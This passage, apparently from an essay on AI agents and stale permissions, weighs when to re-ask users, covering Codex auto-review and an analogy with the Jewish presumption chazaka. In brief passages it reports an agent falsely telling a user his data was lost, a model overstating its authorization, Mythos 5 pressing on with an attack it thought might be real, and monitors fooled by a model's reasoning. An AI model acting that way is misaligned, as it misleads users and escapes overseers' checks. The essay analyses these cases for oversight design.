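Asking whether a permission still holds takes time, so it makes sense only when p × H is greater than c, where p is the probability that the permission has lapsed, H is the harm from acting without it, and c is the harm from stopping to ask.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that permission to delete some backups has lapsed, and deleting them without permission would cost $5,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5,000, or $100. If asking the user takes $5 worth of their time, the agent should ask. But if the agent only wants to move the backups to another folder, and moving them back would cost $50, the expected loss is $1, so it should go ahead without asking.

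If asking the user costs $5, the agent should ask before the deletion unless the chance that the permission has lapsed is below 0.1 percent, but it can move the files without asking until that chance reaches 10 percent. If such permissions lapse at a constant 2 percent a day, the agent can keep moving files for about five days after the user last confirmed the permission, but it should ask about the deletion even on the first day. The same permission can therefore be recent enough for one action and too old for another, so a single expiry date won't work for both.

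Harm that can be undone at first may also become permanent. A user can easily move files back from the wrong folder if she notices that they are missing, but not if she empties the folder a month later without noticing. Lemkin could recover his data, but he might have given up if he had believed the agent when it said he couldn't.

The calculation depends on the agent's estimate of p, which can be badly wrong. In one of Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 put the probability that it was authorized at 95 percent when it had no authorization. But when the stakes are high, the formula can still give the right answer even if the agent is quite overconfident. Mythos 5 estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real when researchers asked, and lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 percent when they challenged it for proceeding anyway. If the attack would do $100,000 of damage to a real target, even a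 1 percent chance means an expected loss of $1,000, so by its own estimate the model should have stopped to ask.

### The case against constant asking

OpenAI moved away from having its coding agent, Codex, ask the user before every action that could go wrong. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval for anything outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected seven. Codex then found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

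If each interruption cost $5, asking about all 720 actions would cost $3,600. Even with a reviewer who judged every action correctly, this would be worthwhile only if the seven bad actions would have caused more than about $514 of harm each. An agent that can delete data could well cause that much harm, but most users would see only a long series of harmless requests.

Trębacz and colleagues report that some frustrated users switch Codex to full access, which removes all the restrictions. A rule that requires an agent to ask too many questions can therefore leave it with less supervision than a rule that requires few.

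Others continue to approve requests but stop reading them. In the backups example, a question prevents an expected loss of $100 only if the user always notices that the permission has lapsed. If she notices half the time, the question is worth $50. If she is used to pressing "approve" and notices 2 percent of the time, it is worth $2, less than it costs. So if an agent asks unnecessary questions about moving files, the important question about deleting them may no longer be worth asking.

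If a user approves a request without reading it, her approval is also poor evidence of what she permits later. An agent may record the approval and presume that the permission continues, even though she never considered what she was allowing.

An automatic reviewer avoids tiring the user, but it can make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block harmful actions as they happen, caught it reliably. A reviewer is more useful if it checks what the agent is about to do and who authorized it, without relying on the agent's account of the situation.

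People can also keep questions to a minimum by planning ahead. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant quoted by Goldman, finds that most people either trust agents too much or check everything they produce. She recommends deciding in advance which tasks to delegate fully, which to review quickly and which to leave to a person. An agent that works overnight could finish all the reversible work and leave one list of questions for the morning.

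### How far does the comparison with chazaka go?

Logicians have used Jewish law as an example in work on how artificial agents should handle norms. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) treats obligations and permissions as defaults that a change of context can defeat. One example is the rule that a man should wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing verses from the Torah) when he prays, unless it is night. This example involves a known exception, not chazaka's presumption that an earlier status continues.

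However, their kind of default can express such a presumption. A default has the form B : C / D, meaning that if B is proven and nothing proves that C is false, one may conclude D. If B is "the user granted permission", and C and D are both "the permission still holds", the default is the law of inertia applied to permissions.

Conflicts between defaults are harder to handle. Suppose one default preserves a May permission to delete the files and another preserves a June prohibition. If neither has priority, one consistent set of conclusions lets the agent delete them and another forbids it. Piazza and Sabatini favor a "credulous" approach, which accepts a conclusion if it belongs to at least one such set, because a more skeptical agent would dismiss valid obligations too early. But a credulous agent could also conclude that it may delete the files. Their system lets a programmer attach exceptions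 to a rule, so the programmer could specify that a later prohibition defeats an earlier permission, but someone has to decide that it should.

Chazaka is a useful model for deciding whether a permission or instruction still holds, because it separates the last known status from evidence of change, and the rabbis worked out what happens when two earlier statuses conflict. But the comparison fails in several ways.

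An agent has less need of a presumption than a bather does. A bather can't go back and measure how much water a ritual bath held last week, but a user usually knows what she wants and can tell the agent. Ri held that a tenant must ask the owner about leaven if the owner is in town, and a user who is online is even easier to reach.

Chazaka also depends on someone remembering the last known status, as the caretaker remembers measuring the bath. After compaction, an agent may have lost both the instruction and any sign that one existed, so it has no status to presume. It is more like the man who cannot remember whether he added the phrase about rain to his prayer. In his case, the law presumes that he followed his habit. An agent's habit is to finish its task, and it may break a forgotten prohibition to do so. This is a good reason to keep prohibitions in a record that compaction cannot alter.

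The rabbis' rulings about the bath didn't depend on the odds or the amount at stake. Such a rule is easy to follow, but an agent that treated a $50 mistake like a $5,000 one would ask too often or too rarely.

Finally, many copies of an agent may apply the same rule at once. If a developer's agents rely on 10,000 old permissions in a day and 2 percent have lapsed, they will act without permission 200 times. A person who relies on a presumption a few times a year may never be wrong, but the developer can be sure that some of its agents will be. Elyashiv gave much the same reason for treating a restaurant's lettuce as infested.
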